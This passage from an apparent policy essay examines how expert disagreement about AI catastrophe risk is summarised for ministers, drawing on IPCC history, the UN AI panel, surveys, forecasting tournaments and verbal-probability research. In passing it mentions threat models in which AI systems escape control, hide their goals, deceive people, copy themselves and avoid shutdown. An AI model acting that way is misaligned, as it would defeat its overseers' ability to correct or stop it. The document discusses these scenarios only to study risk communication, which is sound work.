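Stirling illustrated the danger of single answers with 63 studies of the health and environmental harm caused by different energy technologies. Most of the studies gave fairly narrow ranges, so a minister who read only one would have felt well informed, but together they supported no clear ranking of the technologies. Stirling wanted advice to be "plural and conditional", setting out several reasonable readings of the evidence along with the assumptions behind each. Politicians would then have to make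 their choice openly and couldn't claim that it followed from the science alone.

In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty studied American geneticists whom the National Academy of Sciences had asked in the 1950s to advise on the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They disagreed about how much genetic harm a given dose would do, and they weighed reporting that disagreement accurately against their worry that revealing its extent would weaken their authority. Beatty argues that members of a group can let a position stand as the group's without believing it themselves. Readers can therefore tell from a consensus text what the members were willing to sign, but not what they believed.

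Luntz's memo supports a fair objection to plural advice, because people who want delay can use the disagreements that such advice reports. But publishing the range of estimates also makes selective quotation easier to catch. If a minister cites only the lowest estimate, an opposition MP can read out the others.

### Five invented experts

A summary can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose a government asks five experts for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, and they answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. An adviser who wants one number can combine these answers in at least three ways.

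The mean is the sum divided by five, or 76.1 ÷ 5 = 15.2%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The geometric mean of odds requires converting each answer to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The five answers become odds of about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. Their product is about 0.000000133, and the fifth root of that is 0.042. Converted back to a probability, this is 0.042 ÷ 1.042, or about 4%.

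| Method | Result | Which answers matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | The highest. If the most worried expert dropped out, it would fall to 6.5% |
| Median | 5% | The middle one. The others could move a long way without changing it |
| Geometric mean of odds | About 4% | The lowest. If the most sceptical expert said 0.001%, it would fall below 2%, while the mean would stay at 15.2% |

The mean is right for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the correct number. The geometric mean of odds responds sensibly to new evidence, because if all five experts learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too. The median is simple, and one extreme estimate can't move it far. But here the choice of method changes the answer by a factor of almost four.

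Summarising the estimates in words is no safer. "Most experts think a catastrophe unlikely" is true, since three of the five put the chance at 5% or less and nobody put it above 50%. "Several experts see a substantial chance" is also true, since three put it at 5% or more, and few governments would accept a 5% chance of mass death from anything else. The expert who said 5% counts towards both statements. Two honest advisers could each send a different one to a minister, and the ministers would then disagree about what the experts had said.

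A consensus statement would do no better. All five could sign "we cannot rule out a catastrophe", which is close to what Angela McLean's office wrote in 2023, but they could also have signed it if each had put the probability at 0.1%. Listing the five numbers would take less space than the statement.

### What agreement did to climate science

The IPCC's record is the best evidence of how consensus affects warnings over time. *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, compared earlier projections with what had happened since. It concluded that scientists had more often understated than exaggerated the main changes, including sea-level rise. It attributed this more to professional habits than to political pressure. Scientists value restraint and distrust dramatic claims, so they ask for more evidence before making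 one.

Michael Oppenheimer, Oreskes and others followed this up in *Discerning Experts* (2019), a study of how scientists assessed acid rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that assessors feel a strong need to speak with one voice, and explained how this can unintentionally lower an estimate. Suppose most members of a panel think a number lies between 1 and 10, while a few think it could reach 100. The panel reports 1 to 10 because that is the range everyone accepts as possible.

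The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future speeding-up of the flow of ice into the sea, because the IPCC's experts couldn't agree on how to estimate it. The text explained the omission, but 59 centimetres was easy to read as a worst case. The 2021 assessment handled the problem better. It gave a likely range and separately stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

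The IPCC's projections of average warming have held up fairly well, and its 2007 assessment overstated the risk to Himalayan glaciers by falsely claiming they could vanish by 2035. In 2010, a review by the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, recommended that IPCC authors document how they had considered the full range of views. That would help against both understatement and overstatement.

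Governments can shorten the message further. They approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can veto changes that misstate the science, but they can't make delegates accept a sentence. When governments met in Berlin in 2014 to approve a summary on cutting emissions, the economist Robert Stavins, a lead author, complained that they had removed about three quarters of the passage on international cooperation. The full report, which few ministers read, kept the material.

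Bommasani concedes that the IPCC's method may have played down extreme possibilities, and he notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A consensus on AI would not necessarily play them down too. Climate scientists all expected the sea to rise, so agreement cut off the highest estimates. Some AI experts think the danger is close to zero, so the agreed figure depends more on who joins the panel than it did for climate. All five invented experts could accept "at least 0.1%". If the two most sceptical declined to join, the other three could accept "at least 5%", which is fifty times higher, though nobody had changed their mind.

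### How the AI panels choose authors and hear governments

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Governments and organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau of experts selects them | More than 30 writers work under a chair, Yoshua Bengio | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| What governments can do | Comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Give the co-chairs their views up to twice a year |
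| What the authors stand behind | A text they reached by discussion, without voting | A synthesis that need not match any contributor's views | A "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full |

The *International AI Safety Report* gives its writers the final say over its text. They send early drafts to specialists before the government nominees and other reviewers see one, and they take up comments "where appropriate" (Bengio et al.). The governments and bodies listed as nominating advisers for 2026 include China, India and the EU but not the United States. Ministers from Britain and India could write what they liked in their forewords but had no say over the rest of the report.

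The writers disagree about how dangerous AI is. Sayash Kapoor, who thinks AI is a normal technology, worked alongside Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the possibility that AI progress suddenly speeds up. The document carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio or anyone else who worked on it, so it is less of a consensus than its readers tend to assume. More than 100 experts contributed, but nobody counted how many agreed with each statement.

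The UN chose its panel more formally. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asked for an open call, a balance of regions and sexes, and no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. It gave governments' nominations "due consideration" but did not guarantee their selection. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed the candidates. The 40 people chosen come from 37 countries.

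Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he describes how governments argued over their own role in the panel. Developing countries wanted some way to guide it, and richer ones fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The compromise was a vague resolution. The IPCC has a plenary of governments that sets its rules of procedure, whereas the AI panel's members have to write their own. The resolution has no rule for handling disagreements among members, and it doesn't require them to record dissent.

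Keeping governments out of the text protects it from what Stavins saw in Berlin, but governments that haven't approved a summary also haven't committed to it. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, a US representative called the selection nontransparent. She added that Washington would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving a Russian-nominated expert, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, by Oweke's count. Members have to disclose their interests, but Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* contrasts this with the European Medicines Agency,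 which publishes each expert's disclosure form in a searchable database.

### How they word loss of control

The first edition of Bengio's report, published in January 2025, described three expert views on loss of control in the next several years. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list of research problems that scientists had agreed on, quoted the passage in full.

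In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others consider them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention". The second group now includes both people who expect loss of control and people who think it improbable but worth guarding against. This grouping fails the test of spread, although expert opinion had hardly narrowed. A minister who read only the 2026 summary wouldn't guess that a serious expert could call takeover a coin flip, as Christiano did that November.

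In other ways the new edition is better. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: whether AI systems will become capable of escaping control, whether they will tend to use that capability, and whether people will deploy them where they can do harm. They also report that sceptics think the necessary capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. If monitoring is what reassures the sceptics, a minister can usefully ask whether companies are monitoring their systems, and how well.

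Neither edition reports how many experts hold each view. "Some" and "others" would describe the five invented experts, but also a group of 99 worried experts and one who isn't.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had an explicit mandate to record disagreement as well as consensus. Its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, came out on 1 July 2026. Its members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning that they weren't unanimous. On loss of control, the panel stated that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that present oversight can't manage it adequately (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The passage doesn't cover how likely loss of control is or the views of experts who think the fear unfounded. Loss of control also isn't on the panel's list of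 areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, which covers productivity, jobs, biological and chemical misuse and four other topics.

The same panel described disagreement about the economy much better. It reported that forecasts differ by a factor of ten, from a productivity gain of under 1% over a decade to full automation, with output growing tenfold while wages collapse. It named the assumptions behind the extremes. It also noted that economists disagree mostly about how labour markets will absorb AI and much less about whether AI will advance. So the panel's members knew how to describe a dispute and had room to do it.

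One can only guess why they didn't do so for loss of control. They had three months from their first meeting, and only some of them work on the subject. They may also have chosen wording that everyone could accept. A sceptic who thinks the risk is tiny can still agree that "the risk grows as AI systems gain freedom to act", but a sentence about how large it is would have divided the panel. If so, the panel left out the size of the risk and the disagreement over it but kept the alarming verb "grows", so seeking consensus probably made the claim sound stronger, unlike in the climate case. The panel has been more careful since the break-in at Hugging Face, and in its September brief on that incident it declined to predict severe loss of control.

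Readers took the July text as settled science. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praised it for moving the debate from "a competition of opinions" to a consensus based on evidence, which is more than the panel's members had claimed.

### A consensus about measurement

Experts who can't agree on how likely a catastrophe is may still agree on other things that governments need to know. This is the idea behind Bommasani's proposal. Bommasani, a lead writer of California's report, argues that nobody has the job of forming a scientific consensus on AI policy. Bengio's team summarises evidence, which Bommasani thinks should remain its purpose, and the international AI summits are too political. In 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, wanted to address the full spectrum of risk, and in 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance,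 said he hadn't come to talk about safety.

He suggests three things NeurIPS could try. It could appoint a working group that meets all year and presents its conclusions at the conference. It could invite papers that try to build agreement, for example by surveying researchers or explaining why studies conflict. And it could hold debates on open questions and poll the community before and after.

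The questions Bommasani proposes for a vote are narrower than whether AI will kill everyone. He asks which tests of AI models measure what they are meant to measure, and what those tests cost. He also asks whether a law should single out risky models by the computing power used to train them, by test results, or by some combination. Governments already write such tests and thresholds into law, as in California's SB 53. He deliberately leaves out questions such as whether to regulate AI now.

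The Singapore list suggests that this can work. Its contributors reported that experts disagree on how likely loss of control is, quoting the three groups, but still agreed on what research would help. This is more useful to a minister than a report that leaves out either point.

The proposal's weak spot is who would form the consensus. Bommasani admits that industry is heavily represented among NeurIPS attendees and has a place in the conference's leadership, and that the conference depends heavily on industry money. He believes NeurIPS could manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review, but the high share of undisclosed industry ties in leading journals is a reason to doubt that. A machine learning conference is also poorly suited to settling how hard it is to grow a virus. Bommasani's warning that parallel efforts can fragment a consensus now applies to his own proposal,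 because the UN has its own panel. He wrote the paper before that panel existed, and doubted in a late footnote whether it would survive American hostility.

### What surveys and structured arguments have found

Surveys avoid the problem of jointly signed sentences because each expert answers alone. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024), polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, and the means were around 15%, a gap much like the one in the invented example. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

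The median answer rose to 10% when the question mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI, even though extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any cause. Many respondents evidently didn't have a settled number in mind. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting what will happen this century. The survey is decent evidence that worry is common in the field, but weak evidence about the size of the danger.

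Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts was smaller, but it asked them the reasons for their views. He found two clusters, people who see AI as a tool that its users can control and people who see it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Yet 78% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which doesn't suggest an evenly divided field. The sample was too small to show how large each cluster is among AI researchers in general.

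In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament in which 169 participants debated such risks. About half were specialists in various risks and half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. After months of discussion, neither group had persuaded the other. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

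One of the tournament's questions, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, has since been settled. The specialists' median forecast was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, but several systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The superforecasters' larger error is some reason to trust their low estimates of the danger less, though not a strong one, because someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep control of it.

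For a follow-up in 2023, the institute picked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe through AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups spent weeks looking for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer to a question like that would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Much of the rest came from deeper assumptions about the burden of proof. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before believing in something so extraordinary, while the worried participants thought that building machines more capable than people should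 be presumed dangerous until somebody showed otherwise.

The groups were closer on a longer view. The sceptics' median estimate for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or wellbeing, was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. A minister who heard only the figures of 0.12% and 20% would not know this.

This evidence suggests that longer meetings are unlikely to produce agreement on likelihood. A panel could instead publish the individual estimates, the events that would change them, and the assumptions that no event is likely to change. Bengio and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2026 by using forecasts from the institute and scenarios from the OECD, though these concerned how capable AI will become.

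### False balance and the two-camp summary

A report of disagreement can also mislead readers through false balance, in which an adviser or reporter gives two positions equal weight although the experts do not. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined a sample of articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that human activity was causing the warming and the view that natural variation alone could explain it. Scientists were nowhere near evenly divided, so by following an ordinary rule of fairness, the journalists gave readers a false idea of what scientists thought.

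For AI, the surveys rule out the simplest version of this mistake. Neither side is a fringe, so an adviser who presents only the worried or only the sceptical has no climate-style majority to justify it. But presenting exactly two sides is also misleading. An adviser who summarises the five invented experts by quoting the most sceptical and the most worried will write "estimates range from 0.1% to 50%". A reader who splits the difference gets 25%, five times the median and well above any of the three averages. The summary of OPECST's report paired LeCun with Elon Musk, which pushed readers the other way because one of the two was easy to dismiss. Both summaries leave out the people in the middle, who according to Grace and colleagues make up a large part of the field.

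Two camps can also result from how a study chose its participants. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its 22 people because they disagreed, which was the right way to study disagreement, but quoting their 0.12% and 20% as the two opinions that AI experts hold would be a mistake.

The same person can also belong to both camps, depending on the question. Gary Marcus would agree with the worried that superintelligence will come eventually, and with the sceptics that no takeover will come soon.

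Two camps are sometimes a fair description. A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to require a licence before a company trains a model, produces people for and against. Opinions may also cluster at two ends, as those of Field's respondents seemed to on whether AI is a tool or an agent. In that case the adviser should say how many people are at each end and how they were found. If opinions are spread out, as estimates of the chance of catastrophe are, the adviser can describe several groups, as the 2025 edition of Bengio's report did with three, and add the numbers that it lacked. For the invented panel this takes two sentences: "Of five experts, two put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% or less, one at 5%, one at 20% and one at 50%. They differ mostly over whether future systems will try to escape control, and less over whether those systems will be able to."

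## Numbers, words or scenarios

Officials who prepare a minister's papers often cut two careful sentences about five experts down to a phrase such as "a remote chance", and the minister has to guess what probability that means. Psychologists have tested for decades how people interpret such phrases, mostly in sentences about climate change, official statistics and military intelligence. Nobody seems to have run the same experiments with statements about AI catastrophe, but several of the results are relevant.

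### What readers make of "unlikely"

A verbal probability is a word or phrase used in place of a numerical chance. One reader may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to the 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. The IPCC tries to prevent this by defining its terms in a table, where "very unlikely" means a chance below 10% and "likely" means one above 66%. Budescu, Broomell and Por found in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009) that American readers often misread the terms even when they had the table.

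Budescu, Por and colleagues then tested 25 groups of people in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* puts the total at about 10,000 people. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the chance the scientists had in mind. Some could click a link to the IPCC's table of definitions, while others saw the numbers in brackets next to the words. Interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions 27% of the time with the link and 40% with the brackets. People opened the table only about one time in eight.

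Readers also tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the scientists meant, overestimating small chances and underestimating large ones. An adviser who writes that an AI takeover is "very unlikely" may therefore alarm readers more than intended, while one who writes that it is "very likely" may not alarm them enough.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar test on 924 members of the public, using sentences from US intelligence reports. The test measured how far each reader's range for a term overlapped with the official one. Someone who thinks "very unlikely" means 1% to 15%, when the official range is 5% to 20%, scores 10 ÷ 19, or 53%, because the two ranges share ten percentage points and together cover 19. The average score was 32% for people who saw only words and 66% for people who saw numbers in brackets. Putting the numbers in a linked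 table or a pop-up note made little difference. Readers did worst on "unlikely" and "very unlikely", the terms that advisers on catastrophe need most.

The wording of a probability can also influence readers separately from how likely it makes an event seem. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes an experiment about Marianne, a migraine patient considering a new treatment. Nearly all the people who read that there was "some possibility" it would help advised her to try it, compared with only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. Yet people took both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 30% to 35%. "Some possibility" makes readers think of reasons why something might happen, while "quite uncertain" makes them think of reasons why it might not. An adviser's choice of phrase could therefore influence a minister's decision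 about AI even if the adviser states the odds accurately.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Advisers understandably fear that admitting how little they know will make people stop listening. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers.

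In the first, 1,122 people read a short text giving a figure for British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only the figure. A second also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people. A third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the figure, out of seven, was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The 0.21 drop with the range was too small to distinguish from chance.

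Across the four experiments, a range reduced trust in the number slightly, but the vague sentence reduced it by more than three times as much. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted a migration figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty around it. On the BBC site, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% trusted it as much as readers who saw 3.9% alone. A 2023 follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, advises against turning a range into a general statement that some uncertainty exists.

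The experiments also show the limits of ranges. Doubling the width of a range didn't make people see the figure as more uncertain. In one experiment, a range on its own reduced trust, while a range with a central figure did not. All the ranges described things that statisticians can measure. People might well see a range of 0.1% to 50% for AI catastrophe as an admission of ignorance, and they would be partly right.

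### Officials as readers

Most of these participants were members of the public. The closest study of officials, *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023), surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly mid-level government staff of the kind who brief ministers. The rest were researchers and staff of aid agencies.

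Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a cash or school meals programme on enrolment. They then saw invented results from two new studies and assigned probabilities again. The results came with narrow confidence intervals, which are ranges that show how precise an estimate is, with wide ones, or with none. The researchers could then compare each person's updated beliefs with those given by Bayes' rule for combining old beliefs with new evidence.

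Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 points, with a margin (standard deviation) of 1, and a study finds 4. Under the rule, the official should close a share of the gap equal to the square of their own margin divided by the sum of the squares of both margins. If the study's margin is also 1, the share is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or a half, and the new estimate is 3. If the study's margin is 3, the share is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or a tenth, and the new estimate is 2.2. Vivalt and Coville found that people distinguished between precise and imprecise results much less than the rule requires. People were also too sure of their updated beliefs, and the range they considered 95% certain was 31% narrower than it should have been.

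Policymakers were initially more confident than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes, but the three groups made similar mistakes with new evidence. All three also gave more weight to good news than to bad. If the same holds for AI, a reassuring estimate will change a minister's views more than an alarming one, but nobody has tested that.

People paid more attention to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of its confidence interval. An adviser might likewise state how many experts gave each answer. That would show how much the experts disagree, but it could make their answers seem more precise than they are if they all learned from the same few papers.

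### A scale that governments already use

British intelligence analysts face much the same problem, because they have to tell ministers about events that no one can calculate from past frequencies. Defence Intelligence developed a common scale in the early 2000s, and analysts across the UK government now use an updated form. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives seven terms:

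- *Remote chance*: above 0% to about 5%
- *Highly unlikely*: about 10% to 20%
- *Unlikely*: about 25% to 35%
- *Realistic possibility*: about 40% to just under 50%
- *Likely* or *probable*: about 55% to 75%
- *Highly likely*: about 80% to 90%
- *Almost certain*: about 95% to just under 100%

Analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on how good their information is, how carefully they examined it and how fast the situation is changing. This rating is separate from the likelihood, so an analyst can think an AI takeover is a remote chance but have low confidence in that judgement. A minister should then probably spend more on investigating the risk than if confidence were high.

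The government uses words because numbers look more exact than most intelligence judgements are. But it also warns analysts against statements that only seem to contain a judgement, such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen". The 2026 scenarios from Angela McLean's office include a finding in almost that form, that AI could cause existential harm without government intervention.

The scale has a serious weakness for rare disasters, as the forecasting studies' estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100 show. The table compares it with the IPCC's scale, the European Food Safety Authority's scale (from its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*), and the likelihood bands in Britain's National Risk Register.

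| Median estimate | UK intelligence | IPCC | EFSA | Risk register band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 0.12% | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely | Almost impossible | Under 0.2% |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely | Almost impossible | 0.2% to 1% |
| AI specialists, 3% | Remote chance | Very unlikely | Extremely unlikely | 1% to 5% |
| Worried group, 20% | Highly unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | 5% to 25% |

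The sceptics' and AI specialists' estimates differ by a factor of 25, but both count as a "remote chance" on the intelligence scale. The worried group's estimate, a one-in-five chance of disaster, counts as "highly unlikely". McLean's office used that phrase in 2023 for what many experts believed, though most of them surely meant well below 10%. The risk register's bands suit catastrophes better because they divide the range below 5% into three. They cover a few years, not a century, so an adviser who borrowed them would also have to state the period.

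### Three phrases with no upper limit

Advisers on AI often avoid all these scales and write that a catastrophe "cannot be ruled out", that nobody "can guarantee" it won't happen, or that it has a "non-zero likelihood". Taken literally, each phrase means only that the chance is above zero, which is true whether it is one in a billion or 99%, so readers who want an estimate have to guess.

Statements that a harm cannot be ruled out are easy to confuse with findings. No scientist can guarantee that a new medicine will never kill anyone, but drug regulators can report how many patients it harmed in trials. Teigen, citing earlier work, lists "it cannot be ruled out" among phrases too vague to be useful.

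The phrase does have some meaning when the writer is testing against a stated limit, such as a company's earlier decision about how much help with biological weapons a model could give before safeguards were needed. An adviser who repeats the phrase also needs to report the limit.

These phrases persist partly because everyone can agree to them. They also protect the adviser, since the phrases can't be proved wrong whether or not the catastrophe happens.

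### "Non-zero likelihood" in the House of Lords

In its February 2024 report *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted that there was no consensus on the long-term likelihood of existential risk. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, thought they were only a piece of the puzzle, but couldn't say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to find the rest. Some surveys gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035.

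The committee wrote that this indicated a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risks materialising, although none of it was an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The committee added that these risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten.

The committee improved on the bare phrase by giving both a size and a timetable. But it gave no numbers, and its terms conflict if read on the intelligence scale. On that scale, a "remote chance" is at most about 5%, and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%. A catastrophe that is "highly likely" not to happen within ten years therefore has a 10% to 20% chance of happening in that time, and the chance within ten years can't be larger than the chance of its ever happening. The committee borrowed its categories of damage from the National Risk Register, so an official could reasonably have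 assumed that its likelihood terms were official too.

The committee's formal conclusion, the part ministers are most likely to read, omits the "non-zero likelihood" and keeps only the two statements about when catastrophe won't happen. It also expresses the hope that concern about existential risk will decline. Marianne's case suggests that a minister who read only the conclusion would think of reasons not to worry.

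When peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger returned to the paragraph with the original phrase, "non-zero likelihood", which he said "apparently means a remote chance" (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, 2024). He repeated the three-year limit but not the ten-year one, and remarked that it was little comfort to anyone who hoped to live longer than three years. He then compared spending on prevention to fire insurance and asked the minister, Lord Vallance, who had been chief scientific adviser before McLean, what the government was doing about the risk.

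Strasburger described the size of the risk correctly, calling it small and its probability perhaps very low. But he changed the condition about time, so peers who hadn't read the report would have thought the committee's reassurance ended after three years. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, had drawn the opposite lesson from the same evidence. Whittaker's *Large language models and generative AI* reproduces her statement about "far-off and improbable risks".

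The two may have agreed about the odds. One person can consider a 1% chance far-off and improbable, while another considers it high enough to justify insurance. If the report had given a figure, peers could have seen whether they were arguing about the size of the danger or about how much to spend on reducing it.

### "Cannot guarantee", from press release to headline

On 1 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) released its AI panel's first report with a comment from Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair. He said that if AI's capabilities continue to increase, "science currently cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or because of malicious users. His reason, the growing evidence that AI systems deceive people, is the only part of the statement that bears on how likely the harm is, and he gave no figure.

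Reuters began its story by reporting that the panel had warned there were no guarantees the technology wouldn't cause catastrophic harm. The opening attributed one co-chair's comment to the whole 40-person panel and left out "currently" and the condition about capabilities. Reuters did quote Bengio's full sentence a few lines later.

Newspapers then wrote their own headlines for the Reuters text. Pakistan's The Express Tribune used *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). This added the condition "unchecked", which suggests that checks would remove the danger. In Israel, The Jerusalem Post's headline on the page was about AI outpacing science and policy, but its browser title was *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, a different claim that probably resulted from hasty editing. The Chinese state agency Xinhua quoted Bengio's sentence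 in full under a neutral headline, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Headline writers turned "cannot guarantee" into "may", as Bengio had already done. In the automatic transcript of the launch briefing published by the United Nations, he says that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The change did little harm because the two phrases are logically nearly equivalent and the original sentence gave no size for the risk.

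His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that they were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that 40 scientists who have to agree move towards the centre, and that the report contained the minimum they all accepted. A minister also needs to know the upper limit of the panel's concern. Without it, a worried reader who imagines near-certainty and a sceptical reader who imagines one in a million can both quote the panel.

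### Scenarios without odds

McLean's office left likelihoods out of its 2030 scenarios. Unlike a bare figure such as 3%, a scenario can show how a loss of control might come about and what would have to happen first.

The disadvantage of scenarios is that a reader may take a story for a forecast. No published experiment seems to have tested this on officials reading about AI, but there is evidence from other fields. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it also requires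 the suspension, but the typical estimates were 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first. The extra detail made the event easier to believe. A scenario as detailed as Take-Off, in which the leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems, may have the same effect.

In climate science, modellers published four pathways for greenhouse gases around 2011 without attaching probabilities to them. Many researchers and journalists came to call the highest one "business as usual", as if it were the expected future. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that this pathway was becoming less plausible every year.

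People can also give worst-case warnings too little weight. Teigen cites a study in which readers trusted worst-case climate predictions less than predictions that gave the full range. The Lords committee published several "reasonable worst case" scenarios without giving their likelihoods, including one in which foreign interference undermines confidence in an election. A reader might have taken them for predictions or dismissed them as scaremongering.

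A range with a stated confidence level better preserves a claim's strength, but it has faults. Teigen reports that people often treat every value inside a range as equally likely, so the range needs a central figure. A short range is also easy to quote without its date and assumptions. For a minister deciding how much to spend on prevention, I would put the range first and use the story to explain it.

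### Cheap improvements for each design

McLean's office could also ask its contributors how likely some broad feature of the scenario is, such as a developer being unable to shut down one of its own systems by 2030. The question should be about a broad feature because any detailed story has almost no chance of coming true exactly. The office could then print the answers beside the scenario, using the risk register's bands. An invented example is "seven of ten contributors put this below 1%, two between 1% and 5%, and one at 25%". The office already contributes to the register and knows whom to ask.

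Parliamentary offices could require writers who use "cannot rule out" or a similar phrase in a draft to add the highest and lowest estimates from the specialists interviewed, or to state that none of them would give one. This would be compatible with POST's ban on recommendations, because an estimate isn't a recommendation. Committees could also ask their witnesses for estimates. The Lords committee heard from Russell and Blunsom and could have asked each for a figure and a date. OPECST's rapporteurs, who called existential risk "very hypothetical", could have asked Bengio and LeCun for the same.

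University labs already publish numbers, as Luca Righetti did for epidemics, but briefings leave out the conditions attached to them. The labs could put the starting figure, the new figure and the main assumption in one sentence at the top of every paper. Budescu (2016) similarly advised the IPCC to print the numerical range beside each probability word and to narrow the range where the data allow.

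Labs are also best placed to test whether any of this works. Vivalt and Coville surveyed officials during breaks at workshops, and GovAI and Stanford HAI both teach courses for policymakers. Course staff could show half of a class the phrase "cannot rule out" and the other half a range with a central figure, then ask everyone what probability they think the writer meant.

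## How quickly advice follows new evidence

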